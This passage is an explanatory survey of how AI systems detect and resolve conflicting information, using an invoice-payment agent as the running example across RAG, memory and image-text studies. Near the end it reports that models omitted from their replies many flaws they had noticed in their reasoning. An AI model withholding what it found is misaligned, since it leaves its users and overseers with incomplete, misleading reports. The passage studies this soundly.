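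He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that for every N of 3 or more, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not. Dividing the claims into smaller groups doesn't solve this problem, because a conflict can span two groups that are each consistent.

QXR asks a language model whether all the claims in a set can be true together. If they can't, QXR keeps dividing the set, testing each part together with the claims it may conflict with, until it reaches a minimal conflict. This is a group of claims that cannot all be true but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed, like the order and the two deliveries. QXR then deletes a claim from each conflict it has found and repeats the test. If the model makes no mistakes, finding a conflict of k claims among N takes on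 the order of k × log N questions, so finding a conflict of three among 100 takes a few dozen.

He and colleagues compared QXR with asking a model once for the largest consistent subset of claims. On sets of about 30 claims built from Wikipedia revisions, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the valid claims when asked once and 97% with QXR. When asked once, the model deleted far more claims than it needed to, whereas QXR removes only enough to break each conflict it finds. On a second benchmark, asking once worked slightly better for this model (98% against 96%). Every planted conflict in the Wikipedia sets was between two claims, so the results there provide little evidence about conflicts among three or more.

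A payments agent shouldn't delete anything here, since the three statements don't show which one is wrong. The minimal conflict is still useful because a person can see from it which three records to examine. For quantities, a line of code that adds up the deliveries and compares the total with the order takes less computation and is more reliable, if a developer thought to write it.

### Checking material before it is stored

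The methods so far look for conflicts when a question arrives or in a finished collection. A system can also check each document as it enters the collection, which leaves time for a person to resolve any conflict. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that does this. It splits a new document into chunks of up to 1,000 characters, finds the 30 nearest existing chunks for each, and ignores any that are from the same file or below a similarity threshold. GPT-4o-mini then checks each remaining pair for a conflict. If it finds one, the system withholds the new chunk until the user chooses to keep the old text, the new text or both, or writes a replacement.

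They tested it on 100 documents, each in an original version and a revised version with substituted answers. For 200 questions about the altered passages, the substituted text reached the context 85% of the time without the check and 18% with it. The simulated user always chose correctly, so real reviewers would probably do worse. The effect on answers was much smaller. The share containing the substituted value fell from 3.5% to 0.5%, and accuracy rose from 61.0% to 63.5%, which could be chance. Even without the check, the model seldom repeated the substituted values, perhaps because many were implausible, unlike a wrong price of €25.

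The judge's precision was 95.1% and its recall 78.7%. It typically missed contradictions between chunks that were identical apart from one name or number, where it mentioned the difference but called it immaterial. An amended price is this kind of difference, so a payments system should extract the prices and compare them in code. The judge found 67.4% of real contradictions between Wikipedia passages, and the similarity filter would have reduced this to 59.5%. Developers could not change the balance between false alarms and misses by adjusting the confidence threshold, because the judge gave every conflict a confidence of at least 0.85.

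Choosing "keep the new text" can also cause errors. If a user replaces the €25 clause when the amendment arrives, the agent can no longer check a late invoice for a June delivery. Keeping both versions, with their dates, avoids this.

#### Facts in an agent's memory

An agent's own notes need a similar check, because it may write down a fact wrongly once and read it back many times. ConsistencyGate, by Zhang and Li (2026), compares each candidate fact with its source before storing it. A language model rates how strongly the source supports the fact, from 0 to 1, and does so five times:

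score = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) ÷ 5

The agent stores the fact if the score is at least 0.7. Zhang and Li tested this on sets of facts, half of them false. On synthetic data, the false share of what the agent stored fell from 50% to 1.2%. On two sets of real conversations, it fell only to 34.1% and 36.7%. Based on the published rates, the agent stored about 15 of 50 false facts in the first set and 22 of 41 in the second. It also rejected 42% of the correct facts in the first set, mainly because the conversations only implied them.

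Those figures are for one 32-billion-parameter model, and a 70-billion-parameter model did better on both sets. In the synthetic tests, asking the question five times was hardly better than asking once. Zhang and Li recommend the gate for facts taken from documents and tool results, where the support is usually explicit. The gate tests only whether the source supports the fact, so if the agent reads the superseded contract and notes "this supplier charges €25", the gate will admit the note.

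### Choosing between conflicting sources

Four rules are common for resolving a conflict once a system has found it, and each fails in some part of the invoice example.

| Rule | Works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the newest source | An amendment changes the contract price | The invoice has the wrong price, since it is newer than the contract |
| Prefer the most authoritative source | The invoice and the supplier register give different bank accounts | The contract outranks the order, but the order records a discount agreed later |
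| Follow the majority | One of several independent counts contains a typing error | Contract, order and invoice give €25 and only the amendment gives €22 |
| Ask a person | The documents cannot settle the question | The person doesn't know either, or approves requests without reading them |

ConflictRAG chooses the rule by the type of conflict. For conflicts between dates it prefers the latest source, and for differences of opinion it presents every view. For factual conflicts, a language model scores each source on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. The system then weights each criterion j by

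w_j = (1 − E_j) ÷ (sum of 1 − E over all criteria)

E_j is the entropy of the scores, which is close to 1 when all sources score about the same. A criterion therefore gets more weight when the sources' scores on it differ more. However, a criterion can get a high weight without identifying the correct source. If five documents differ mainly in their dates, recency gets a high weight even where an older document is the legally binding one.

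In 200 factual conflicts, this procedure selected the source that people had judged correct 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose directly. Across three benchmarks, ConflictRAG answered 66–71% of questions correctly, 5 to 6 points more than the best alternative. Wang and colleagues estimate that the gain shrinks to 3–4 points after accounting for the automated judge's bias toward structured answers. Choosing the rule by conflict type seems to matter, since accuracy fell by 7.9 points when the system treated every conflict as factual. However, the system identified the type correctly only 74.3% of the time.

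Many contracts state which document prevails, which gives a company a better way to resolve contradictions than general authority scores. A developer can turn this into a rule for each field: the latest valid amendment sets the price, the delivery record sets the quantity, and the register sets the bank account. These rules only work if the system has recorded what each document is and when it took effect.

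### Conflicts with no single right answer

Sometimes no rule can settle a conflict because the documents don't contain the information needed. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 541 such cases for agents that remember facts about a user, in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*. In some, the right choice depends on a circumstance the user hasn't mentioned, such as whether a colleague is at a desk or on a remote posting. In others, the user's habits keep changing back and forth. In a third group, sources disagree and nothing establishes which one governs, as when an insurer's written policy requires separate claims but someone reports a verbal exception.

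Fixed rules do badly here. In the cases that depended on circumstances, a majority vote among the stored memories was tied 28% of the time, and the margin was one memory or less 71.5% of the time. An agent that always asks avoids committing to the wrong choice, but may delay help it could safely give.

Two language models graded the responses on five abilities, for a total of 20 points. Even with all the relevant memories supplied, the best of five models scored below 15. Every model was weakest at asking the question that would resolve a conflict, and the models were better at recognising conflicts. The memory software also lost information before the models saw it. One product preserved the whole conflict in 92% of cases, but another did so in only 46%, often keeping the facts but losing the dates, circumstances or sources needed to interpret them.

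Yang and colleagues propose that the agent first decide what is unresolved and then choose among six actions: commit, give conditional advice, ask, verify, defer, or try something reversible. This method improved Claude Sonnet 5's responses but left Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score nearly unchanged. For example, an invoice agent might find that the contract says delivery is free but a buyer's note says the supplier may charge for urgent orders. Getting written confirmation of the exception is then better than applying any of the four rules.

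### When the context conflicts with the model's training

A passage can also contradict what the model learned in training. ConflictRAG checks for this by comparing the model's answers with and without the documents, and uses the answer based on the documents if the two differ. The comparison was right 81% of the time in a sample of 100, but favoring the documents is a separate decision that can be wrong.

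In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested six models on 3,629 questions about dated news events, giving them passages that were true, false or uninformative. In one prompt, they told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed. In another, called Verify, they told the models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then either answer from it or abstain.

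For events before the models' training cutoffs, Verify made all five models tested more likely to repeat a false passage. The rate rose from 34% to 87% for o4-mini and from 43% to 75% for GPT-5.1. Verify also did harm when the passage was true, lowering GPT-5.1's accuracy from 92% to 63%, mostly because the model abstained.

The cause seems to be the instruction to answer from the passage. On 902 questions about later events, Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check. All five models repeated false answers more often with this prompt than with the first one, and adding the check made them do so less often. The prompts also differed in wording, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of these instructions. A different prompt, which warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge, recovered 82–99% of the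 correct answers lost with Verify on the older events.

That prompt would be wrong for a private contract, whose price the model cannot have learned. The developer should therefore choose which source takes priority based on the kind of fact. The agent should take the price from company documents. If the invoice and the model give different sales tax rates, either could be out of date, so the agent should look the rate up.

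### Claims credited to the wrong source

Rules of authority work only if the system can identify which source made each claim. Suppose the invoice charges €27 and the agent reports, "According to the contract, the price is €27." A faithfulness check on the pooled context will find €27 in the invoice and accept the statement. Alvarez and colleagues call this misattribution cross-source conflation. In their example, a medical answer cites a patient's chart for a drug's effect on mortality, when the finding comes from a published trial.

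ProvenanceGuard checks support and attribution separately. It splits the answer into claims and matches each claim to the source with the closest embedding. An inference model and a trained classifier then decide whether that source supports the claim. The last step compares that source with the one the answer names.

On 361 claims from a medical agent, the system caught 99% of the claims that should be blocked, but a third of the claims it blocked were fine. It identified the right source for 86% of the claims that had one. It also caught all 50 attributions that the researchers had deliberately swapped between patient records and literature, though those two kinds of source are easy to tell apart. On a harder set with many similar sources, it found the right source only 50% of the time, and got both the source and its relation to the claim right 23% of the time. That 23% fell to 13% when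 the candidates included a different patient's chart on the same topic.

Two contracts written on the same template would pose the same difficulty. Recording the source when the agent reads the value is safer, because "€27" then stays attached to "invoice, line 1" and nobody has to infer where it came from. The random sample of medical answers offered almost no opportunity for this mistake, so how often agents make it in practice is unknown.

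### When several sources agree

Agreement between sources is good evidence if each could have been wrong separately. It is much weaker if they share an origin. For k sources whose errors are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of ρ,

equivalent number of independent sources = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites an earlier result on how correlation between sources' errors (ρ) reduces the number of independent sources they count as. Three sources count as three if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), as 1.5 if ρ = 0.5, and as one if they are exact copies (ρ = 1). At ρ = 0.5, adding more sources never brings the total above 2.

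In the invoice example, the buyer probably copied €25 from the contract into the order, and the supplier copied it from the order into the invoice. The three documents agree, but the price in all of them comes from one decision. The delivery record is independent evidence of the quantity if someone counted the filters, but it provides almost no confirmation if the warehouse copied the number from the supplier's delivery note.

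Copying is common in public sources too. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The researchers then showed language models false claims about invented people. When three outlets carried identical reports instead of one, the share of claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, both small models. Telling these models that all the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims when shown a single report without this note, but none when the note was included with the reprints.

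*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting information from a civil registry and social media posts, sometimes repeating the same user's post. Telling Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition weakened the effect of repetition but did not remove it.

#### Removing the copies

Removing the copies before the model sees them is more reliable. When Metales and colleagues showed only one report from each group of copies, phi4's acceptance of copied false claims fell from roughly 60% to 9%. However, the two models tested also accepted fewer true claims, by 2 and 10 percentage points. Reworded copies are also harder to detect. Text matching caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. A test that compares the names in two reports caught most rewrites, but only 17% of real articles derived from the same source. Detecting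 copies cannot help when sources coordinate on a false claim without copying each other, a problem that belongs under deliberate tampering.

Removing reports as duplicates can also discard information. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and told them to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly in all 744 cases where the reports from each source had independent errors, and their estimates moved further from the correct probability because the second and third reports added evidence. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction did harm when the errors were independent and helped when the reports were exact copies. If two warehouse workers count the same delivery, the system should keep both counts, but it needs only one copy of a forwarded email.

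The same caution applies to using several agents as checkers. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents that share an underlying model, document collection or tool may supply much less independent information than three independent agents would. If all three search the same index and it lacks the amendment, they will all confirm €25.

#### Consistent and wrong

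A contradiction proves that at least one claim is false or applies to a different situation, but claims that agree with each other can still be false. He et al. give the same warning about QXR, and add that removing claims to restore consistency may discard correct evidence that only a minority of sources support.

When the search misses the amendment, the remaining documents agree, so ConflictRAG has no conflict to resolve. Tracing the €25 to its single origin is a reason to trust it less, but doesn't provide the correct figure, €22. A system can detect that the amendment contradicts the contract only by comparing the two, either when someone files the amendment or when a search returns both.

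## Can a system notice when images and text disagree?

In the invoice example, the order and the delivery record are text in a database, but the invoice is a scanned image. To compare them, the system has to turn the image into a claim, such as "the invoice total is €10,800". If the database gives €10,000, the supplier may have overcharged, or the system may have misread a digit and the documents actually agree. A contradiction test for text can't tell these cases apart, because it checks only the claims, not the image.

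*IntroConformal* (2026) lists reading errors that annotators should look for on receipts, including wrong dates, wrong items, misread characters and a subtotal mistaken for the total. Confusing the two amounts can create a false conflict even when every digit is read correctly. If an invoice shows €10,000 before tax and €12,000 with tax, and the database stores the amount before tax, a system that extracts the larger figure will report a €2,000 conflict that doesn't exist.

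*Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) points out that models can also answer the same question differently depending on whether the information is given as text or as an image. Converting information between other formats causes the same difficulty. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes Kontrast, a system that compares text and tables with databases of linked facts. Of the cases that contained a value, 61.4% did not fully match the table. In 22.7% the difference had a clear explanation, such as a change over time or a more precise figure in one source. The others may be real conflicts or mistakes in translating a question into a database query, and Kontrast cannot yet distinguish these from gaps in the database.

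### Checking the scanned total

Suppose the system has read €10,800 on the invoice, but the database gives €10,000. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes checks for extracted values like this one, developed at the Singaporean bank OCBC. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, reads the page and returns a value and a confidence for each field. The stated confidence was a poor guide to whether a value was correct, since correct values had a higher confidence than wrong ones in only 55–74% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model five times and counting how often its answers matched was no better, because models often repeat the same wrong value.

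The next step is to put both values in the same form. The bank's rule for numbers treats the last full stop or comma as a decimal mark if one or two digits follow it, and deletes all other separators. "10.800,00" and "10,800.00" therefore both become 10800.00. Units also need converting, since an invoice for 20 boxes of 20 filters matches an order for 400 filters. The bank's rule for dates is looser. It ignores the order of the numbers in each date and accepts a match if two of them are the same. This works for many formats, but it would treat 1 June 2026 and 1 July 2026 as the same date, which matters because the amended filter price starts in July. A payments system should convert every date to year, month and day, using the supplier's country to determine whether the day or the month comes first in the original.

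The system can then compare the two totals, allowing a difference of half a cent:

|invoice total − expected total| ≤ €0.005

This tolerance is too strict for a check that adds up the lines of an invoice. If the supplier rounds each line to the nearest cent, the sum of n lines can be off by up to n/2 cents.

Here the difference is €800, so the system should recheck the image before anyone contacts the supplier. A separate text-recognition program (OCR) records where each word is on the page. If "10,800" isn't in the OCR text, the model probably misread or invented it. If it appears several times, the system has to work out which one is the total. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) recommends searching beside labels such as "Total:" or "Amount Due:", which also confirms what the number means. Jin and colleagues measure the sharpness, contrast and height of the printed characters,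 compare the model's reading with the OCR text, and check whether the value is where that field usually appears on invoices with a similar layout. A second model also reads the page independently.

Arithmetic helps decide between the two explanations. If the invoice line reads 400 × €27.00, it supports the total of €10,800, and the conflict with the €25 in the order is real. If the line reads 400 × €25.00, either the system misread a zero as an eight in the total or the supplier made a mistake. The system should reread the total from an enlarged image, and a person should check it if the readings still differ.

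Jin and colleagues trained a small model to combine 34 such measurements into one probability that a value is correct. They tested it with two inexpensive models from 2026, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When errors were limited to 10% of the accepted values, the full procedure accepted 49% of the values from real invoices without review, compared with less than 2% when using the models' stated confidence. With a 5% limit, the full procedure accepted 28%.

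Payments need a much lower error rate than this. If each field is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, all five fields of an invoice are right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The models also extracted only 52–54% of the values from real invoices correctly, though strict matching of names and addresses probably explains some of the errors. Rules such as "net plus tax equals total" added little in this test, because the wrong values usually had a valid form. Check digits would catch a misread digit in a supplier's bank account number, but the documents contained no account numbers with check digits.

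### Giving one model both the image and the text

The alternative is to show a model the image and the text together and rely on it to notice a conflict. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (Wu, Kale and Raghunathan, 2025) tested this on 500 photographs, each with a question and a description that contradicted the photograph. It also tested versions of the same conflicts between two texts and between two images. The models, which date from 2024 and include GPT-4o and LLaVA-NeXT, noticed up to 90% of conflicts between two texts or two images, but as few as 3% between a text and an image. They handled two images about as well as two texts, so poor image recognition can't explain the gap. Telling the models to report any conflict raised their scores but did not close the gap.

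The same thing happened between languages. Models detected conflicts between two English texts or two Chinese texts up to five times as often as conflicts between an English text and a Chinese one. A company that uses a model to compare a supplier's Chinese invoice with an English contract could therefore miss conflicts even with perfect text of both.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to an imbalance in how the model divides its attention. Each token's share depends on its raw score relative to the scores of the other tokens. Suppose there are equally many text and image tokens, and the image tokens' raw scores are lower by d:

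image's share of attention = 1 ÷ (1 + e^d)

At d = 2, the image gets 12% of the attention. The imbalance does no harm if the context contains only images, because all the scores are lower by the same amount and the shares don't change.

To test this explanation, they added a constant to the raw scores of the neglected part. Detection rose by 18 points for conflicts between text and images and by up to 43 points for conflicts between two languages. This is good evidence that the imbalance is one cause, though the smaller gain for images suggests that it isn't the only one. The experiment requires access to a model's internals, so they could not run it on GPT-4o. They also tried training. A mixture of separate text and image examples hardly helped, but examples that each contained both a text task and an image task doubled the detection of text-image conflicts in Qwen2.5-VL, even though none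 of the examples contained a conflict.

#### Simple conflicts

The best models of 2025 were much better at this. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025), a benchmark unrelated to the policy checker of the same name, paired everyday photographs with captions in which one object or attribute was wrong. Each of the 1,289 human-checked test cases had a question about the altered detail and four possible answers: the one in the image, the one in the caption, an unrelated one, and "conflicting information".

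| Model | Chose "conflicting" | Chose the image's answer | Chose the caption's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.6% | 69.6% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7.5% | 75.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.8% | 81.5% | 12.8% |

The two leading models also did well without the list of answers, scoring 92% and 81%, so their success did not depend on seeing "conflicting" as an option. Conflicts about numbers were harder to detect, and GPT-5 found only 76% of them. These scores cover only pairs with a conflict, so a model that always answered "conflicting" would get 100%.

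Small models can learn to detect when images and text disagree. After training on about 15,000 examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on conflicting pairs rose from 0% to 77%, while its accuracy on matching pairs fell only from 93% to 91%. *MIC* (2026) similarly reports that a specially trained model identified all nine types of image-claim inconsistency in AI-generated misinformation better than GPT-5.4-mini did.

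#### Conflicts that require several steps

A conflict between an invoice and an order is usually harder to spot than one between a picture of a red car and the word "blue". *CrossCheck-Bench* (Tian, Si and colleagues, 2025) contains 14,690 questions about online product listings, many with planted contradictions. The questions have three levels, which test perceiving one item, combining several, and reasoning about whether they are compatible. Of 13 models from the first half of 2025, GPT-4.1 scored highest with 76.8%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 76.2%. People scored 95.2%.

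The most informative comparison is between three related tasks, each of which adds a requirement to the last. GPT-4.1 scored 98% on finding, recognising and reading items, 76% when the task added a rule, and 65% when it also required comparing attributes across several images. People's scores also fell, but only from 99.5% to 88%.

Asking models to reason step by step improved their rule-based answers by less than two points and made them slightly worse at reading text in a given region. In a two-stage method that worked better, the model first answers and explains its answer, the system marks the parts of the image that the explanation mentions, and the model answers again. This added three to four points on each of the three hardest skills, which is modest evidence that looking at the image a second time helps.

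### When writing in a picture overrides the picture

Sometimes the conflicting text is inside the image itself. A delivery photo may show fine filters in a carton labelled "standard filters". *SIGNPOST-BENCH* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of conflict with street scenes. It used five versions of each of 5,111 scenes: the original, one without its main signs, one with new text that suited the place, one with unrelated text, and one with text that named somewhere else. Twenty models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimated the coordinates of the scenes.

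The median location error rose from 282 km on the original scenes to 1,347 km when the signs named a false place. Where the false place could be found on a map, models put 6.5–20.1% of the scenes within 50 km of it. Every model did worse when the signs were missing, so ignoring all signs would not be a good fix. Better performance on the original scenes didn't guarantee resistance to false signs, as Qwen3-VL-235B beat the 30-billion-parameter version on the originals but did worse than it when the signs were false.

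The prompt allowed only coordinates as an answer, so the models could not report a conflict. In a smaller test, two older models had to list the evidence from the scene and from the text and judge whether the two agreed. A warning about misleading text raised the share of conflicts that Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed from 14% to 49%, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's share from 33% to 19%. The warning did not improve both conflict detection and location estimates for either model. A system that has found a conflict therefore still needs a rule for which evidence to use.

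### Conflicts that nobody asks about

An agent told to pay an invoice may not be told to look for contradictions. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,146 flawed questions, with no hint that anything was wrong. The flaws included contradictions, missing images and impossible requests. On average, the models pointed out 33% of the flaws. Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest rate at 60%, compared with 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 32% for GPT-5.1.

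Contradictions were among the harder flaws. On a 100-point scale that combines noticing a flaw with explaining and handling it well, the average for contradictions was 21, and GPT-5.1 scored 7. Every question in the benchmark had a flaw, so a model that reports flaws too readily would score better. This may partly explain why Qwen3-VL-30B, which recognised only 4% of the conflicts in CLASH, pointed out 55% of the flaws in this benchmark. A company can't assume that a model's rank on one of these benchmarks will hold for its own documents.

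The researchers could also read the reasoning of five models. On average, these models left 46% of the flaws they identified in their reasoning out of their replies. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision. A developer could require the agent to fill in a "conflicts found" field before it pays, although the study didn't test this.

#### Knowing what to compare

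Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report newer and more discouraging results for long documents in *When Figures Disagree with Text*. They collected 31 scientific papers in which human reviewers had found a figure or table that contradicted the text. Six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then reviewed the full papers. Of 1,445 reviews, 61% mentioned the flawed figure, but automatic graders accepted only 3.3% as identifying the contradiction. The true rate is probably lower, because the researchers confirmed only 10 of the 19 accepted reviews they checked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 accepted reviews.

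A follow-up experiment changed one thing at a time. Naming the figure, without calling it flawed, raised the accepted share from 4.3% to 20.4%. A general instruction to check for contradictions did not help, and neither did highlighting the figure or moving it next to its caption. When the models had to choose three figures to check, the accepted share was 4.8%, and their choices included the flawed figure only 34% of the time.

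These contradictions are subtler than a wrong total, and a 17-page paper has many more things to compare than an invoice. But the result is still useful to an accounts department, which already knows which items matter and can name them in its instructions. "Compare the total on the invoice with the total in the order" is likely to work better than "check that the documents are consistent".

### Agents that must find out who is right

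*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 600 tasks in simulated workplaces, in which an agent has to settle a dispute by investigating. In a typical conflict, another agent reports from outdated data that a software release succeeded, while a live dashboard shows that it is failing. The instructions state that the claims conflict, but not which one is true. In 346 of the tasks, the deciding fact appears only in an image.

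GPT-6 Astra did best among the 15 models in the main test, completing 28.7% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5 completed 25.2%. In a separate test that allowed 60 steps instead of 20, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 30.7%. A task counts only if the agent passes every required check, so these low rates don't mean that the models missed most of the conflicts. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the individual checks. Even the best models failed more than 58% of the closing actions, such as releasing a locked file or handing work back.

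Without the images, agents' success rates fell to 11–13% of their original level, even on tasks where the grading did not require an image. Stronger models usually opened the images and cited the right evidence, while weaker ones tended to accept the other agent's report.

Lai and colleagues also compared tasks that only required the agent to investigate a problem with tasks that required it to fix one. The success rate was 28% for investigating and 11% for fixing. Adjusted for a control group, the difference was 18 points, with a wide margin of uncertainty (7 to 29). In the invoice example, finding that the supplier charged €27 is the easier part. The agent then has to hold the payment, request a corrected invoice and make sure nobody pays the original.

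### Field checks or a single judge?

None of these studies tests both approaches on the same invoices, but together they favour extracting the fields and comparing them in code. Code compares the two values, such as 10,800 and 10,000, every time and gives the image and the text equal weight. It also records both values and where each came from. Most of this method's errors come from reading the values, and a second reading can catch many of them.

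*CLASHarness* gives some indirect support. Three of the models it tested can't process images, so they received OCR transcripts instead. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, completed 19.8% of the tasks, while GPT-5.6 Terra, which viewed the images directly, completed 20.0%. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that transcripts are as good as images, but it does show that a system can lose little by turning an image into text first, at least when the deciding fact is a printed value.

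Field checks cover only the fields on a developer's list, so they miss things like a stamp that reads "PAID", a crossed-out quantity or a photo of damaged boxes. To catch these, the system needs a model that looks at the whole page, preferably with specific questions such as "Is there any handwriting or stamp on this page, and what does it say?" If someone wrote "see amendment 1" in the margin of the scanned contract, that question could reveal where the €22 price came from, while a program that extracts only the price would return €25 without the note.

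## How should a system decide which sources to consult?

The scanned invoice and the supplier register each show a bank account. An email in the supplier's folder may give a third, with a request to use it from now on. An agent that searches all the company's documents for "bank account" may find all three and have to work out which is right. A developer can avoid this by deciding in advance that the agent takes bank details only from the register.

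This is an example of deterministic routing, in which a fixed rule determines which source to consult, or which step follows a check, and gives the same result for the same input. The developer has to decide which source settles each kind of fact and what the agent does when a check fails. The agent could read the source again, ask someone, escalate the case to a person with more authority, or stop.

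### A routing table for the invoice agent

| Fact | Source that settles it | Sources to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Unit price | Latest approved amendment in force on the delivery date, otherwise the contract | Purchase order, invoice |
| Quantity received | Delivery record | Invoice |
| Quantity ordered | Purchase order | Invoice |
| Bank account | Supplier register | Invoice, emails |
| Amount claimed | Scanned invoice | Price × quantity received |
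| Amount above which a person must approve | Current payment policy | System prompt |

The agent still reads the sources in the last column, because a difference is informative. If the invoice shows a different account from the register, the supplier may have changed banks, or someone may be impersonating the supplier. But the agent never takes the account details for a payment from an invoice.

The table is short because this agent has one task and the company knows which sources it has. The table doesn't solve the problem of the missing amendment, because the agent then falls back on the contract.

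### Routing by wording, by similarity and by a language model

The table assigns sources by kind of fact, but many systems choose them by the wording of the request. *Learning to Route* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses such rules to choose between a database, a document collection, both, or the model's own knowledge. Each rule adds points to an option's score. For example, a request for a number adds three points for the database, the words "how" or "why" add three for the documents, and a request for a definition adds three for the model's own knowledge. The system picks the option with the highest score and breaks ties in a fixed order. A language model judges which rules apply, so the routing isn't fully deterministic, but a person can read and correct the rules.

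These rules would fail on "What is the contract price per filter?", which asks for a number that is found in a document. Consulting every source by default can also cause errors. When Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini both the database records and the documents, it got many questions wrong that it had answered correctly with only one of the two.

A router can also use embeddings. *Neural Router* (2026) describes an existing framework that compares a request's embedding with those of preset categories and triggers a fixed action for the closest one, without calling a language model. This is fast and works on requests with new wording. But "Which account do we pay?" and "Which account is on the invoice?" are likely to have similar embeddings, even though they need different sources.

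A language model can instead read a description of each source and choose which to consult. This handles unfamiliar requests best, but the choice may change from one run to the next. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) reports that IBM's model service can return slightly different answers to the same request, even when the model is set to pick the most likely word every time.

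One evaluation compared keyword rules, a language model and a combination of the two on 351 requests to an IT monitoring system. Of these, 289 were for one agent, which matches fields between databases, and nearly all of them began with "map", so a keyword rule caught them. The rules almost never recognised the 30 requests for database queries. Most of these were phrased like "Show me ...", and the rules sent many of them to the agent that draws charts. The language model routed most of them correctly. The combined router applied the rules first and called the model only when no rule matched. It did worse than the model alone because the rules misrouted requests that the model would have routed correctly.

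The model's overall accuracy was 94%, but a router that always chose the most common agent would have scored 82%. On macro-F1, which gives every agent equal weight, the model scored 0.83 and that router would have scored 0.23. An accounts department should measure its router the same way, because nearly all its requests are ordinary invoices, while a change of bank details is rare but expensive to get wrong.

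The comparison in *AgentGate* (2026) found the same weakness in rules. A router built from keywords and handwritten safeguards chose the right action 74% of the time but caught none of the requests that needed escalation.

### How well models choose among many sources

A company with hundreds of databases can't write a table that lists the right sources for every question its staff might ask, so a model has to choose them. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on this task in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, using a benchmark called RetailBridge. It has 1,680 questions about a simulated retailer with data in five tables and three text collections. A retail industry expert judged 90% of a sample of the questions to be ones an analyst would ask in practice.

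F1 measures how well a model chooses sources by combining the share of its chosen sources that were needed with the share of the needed sources that it chose. Average scores ranged from 0.34 for Kimi-K2.5 to 0.66 for Qwen3.6-Plus. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.76 on questions that needed one source to 0.61 on the deepest questions that needed several. Its share of correct answers fell more, from 74% to 41%, so it must get many questions wrong after finding the right sources. Telling a system what each source contains helped. When Choi and colleagues gave a simple database-querying system a summary of the tables, their permitted values and the columns that link them, its share of correct answers rose from 18% to 30%.

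*DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) is stricter and covers larger catalogues. In each of its 815 tasks, an agent has to find every database that a request needs, from a catalogue of 11 to 166 databases. In one task, the request is about a song that shares its title with a film, so the agent has to get the title from the film database and pass it to the song database.

| What the agent had to get right | Best result |
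|---|---|
| The exact set of databases | 60.6% |
| Also how they work together, including which result feeds which query | 34.7% |
| Also every query, in a separate experiment | 17.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the first result by searching the catalogue repeatedly, but it found the exact set only 24% of the time when it had to choose from a fixed selection of evidence. The low scores for complete tasks may be partly due to unclear wording, because some requests left out conditions that the correct query included.

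The benchmark also shows that the usual search scores are misleading when a task needs several sources. For tasks that required independent contributions from several databases, the first ten search results contained 84% of the needed databases on average, but all of them for only 61% of the tasks. If the invoice agent finds four of its five sources, its recall is 80%, but it may still pay the wrong amount.

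Asking a clarifying question helped more than anything else Luo and colleagues tried. On 105 ambiguous tasks, one question raised the share of tasks with exactly the right sources from 18–20% to 58–61%. The gain could be smaller in a real office, because a simulated user gave the answers and each task had only two possible meanings. Still, the result suggests that an agent that doesn't know whether "the filter contract" means the Leeds contract or the York one should ask instead of searching both.

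### Approved versions and fixed selectors

Choosing the right source doesn't help if the source contains three versions of the contract and the agent reads the wrong one. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, specify a document store that is meant to prevent this. It works as follows:

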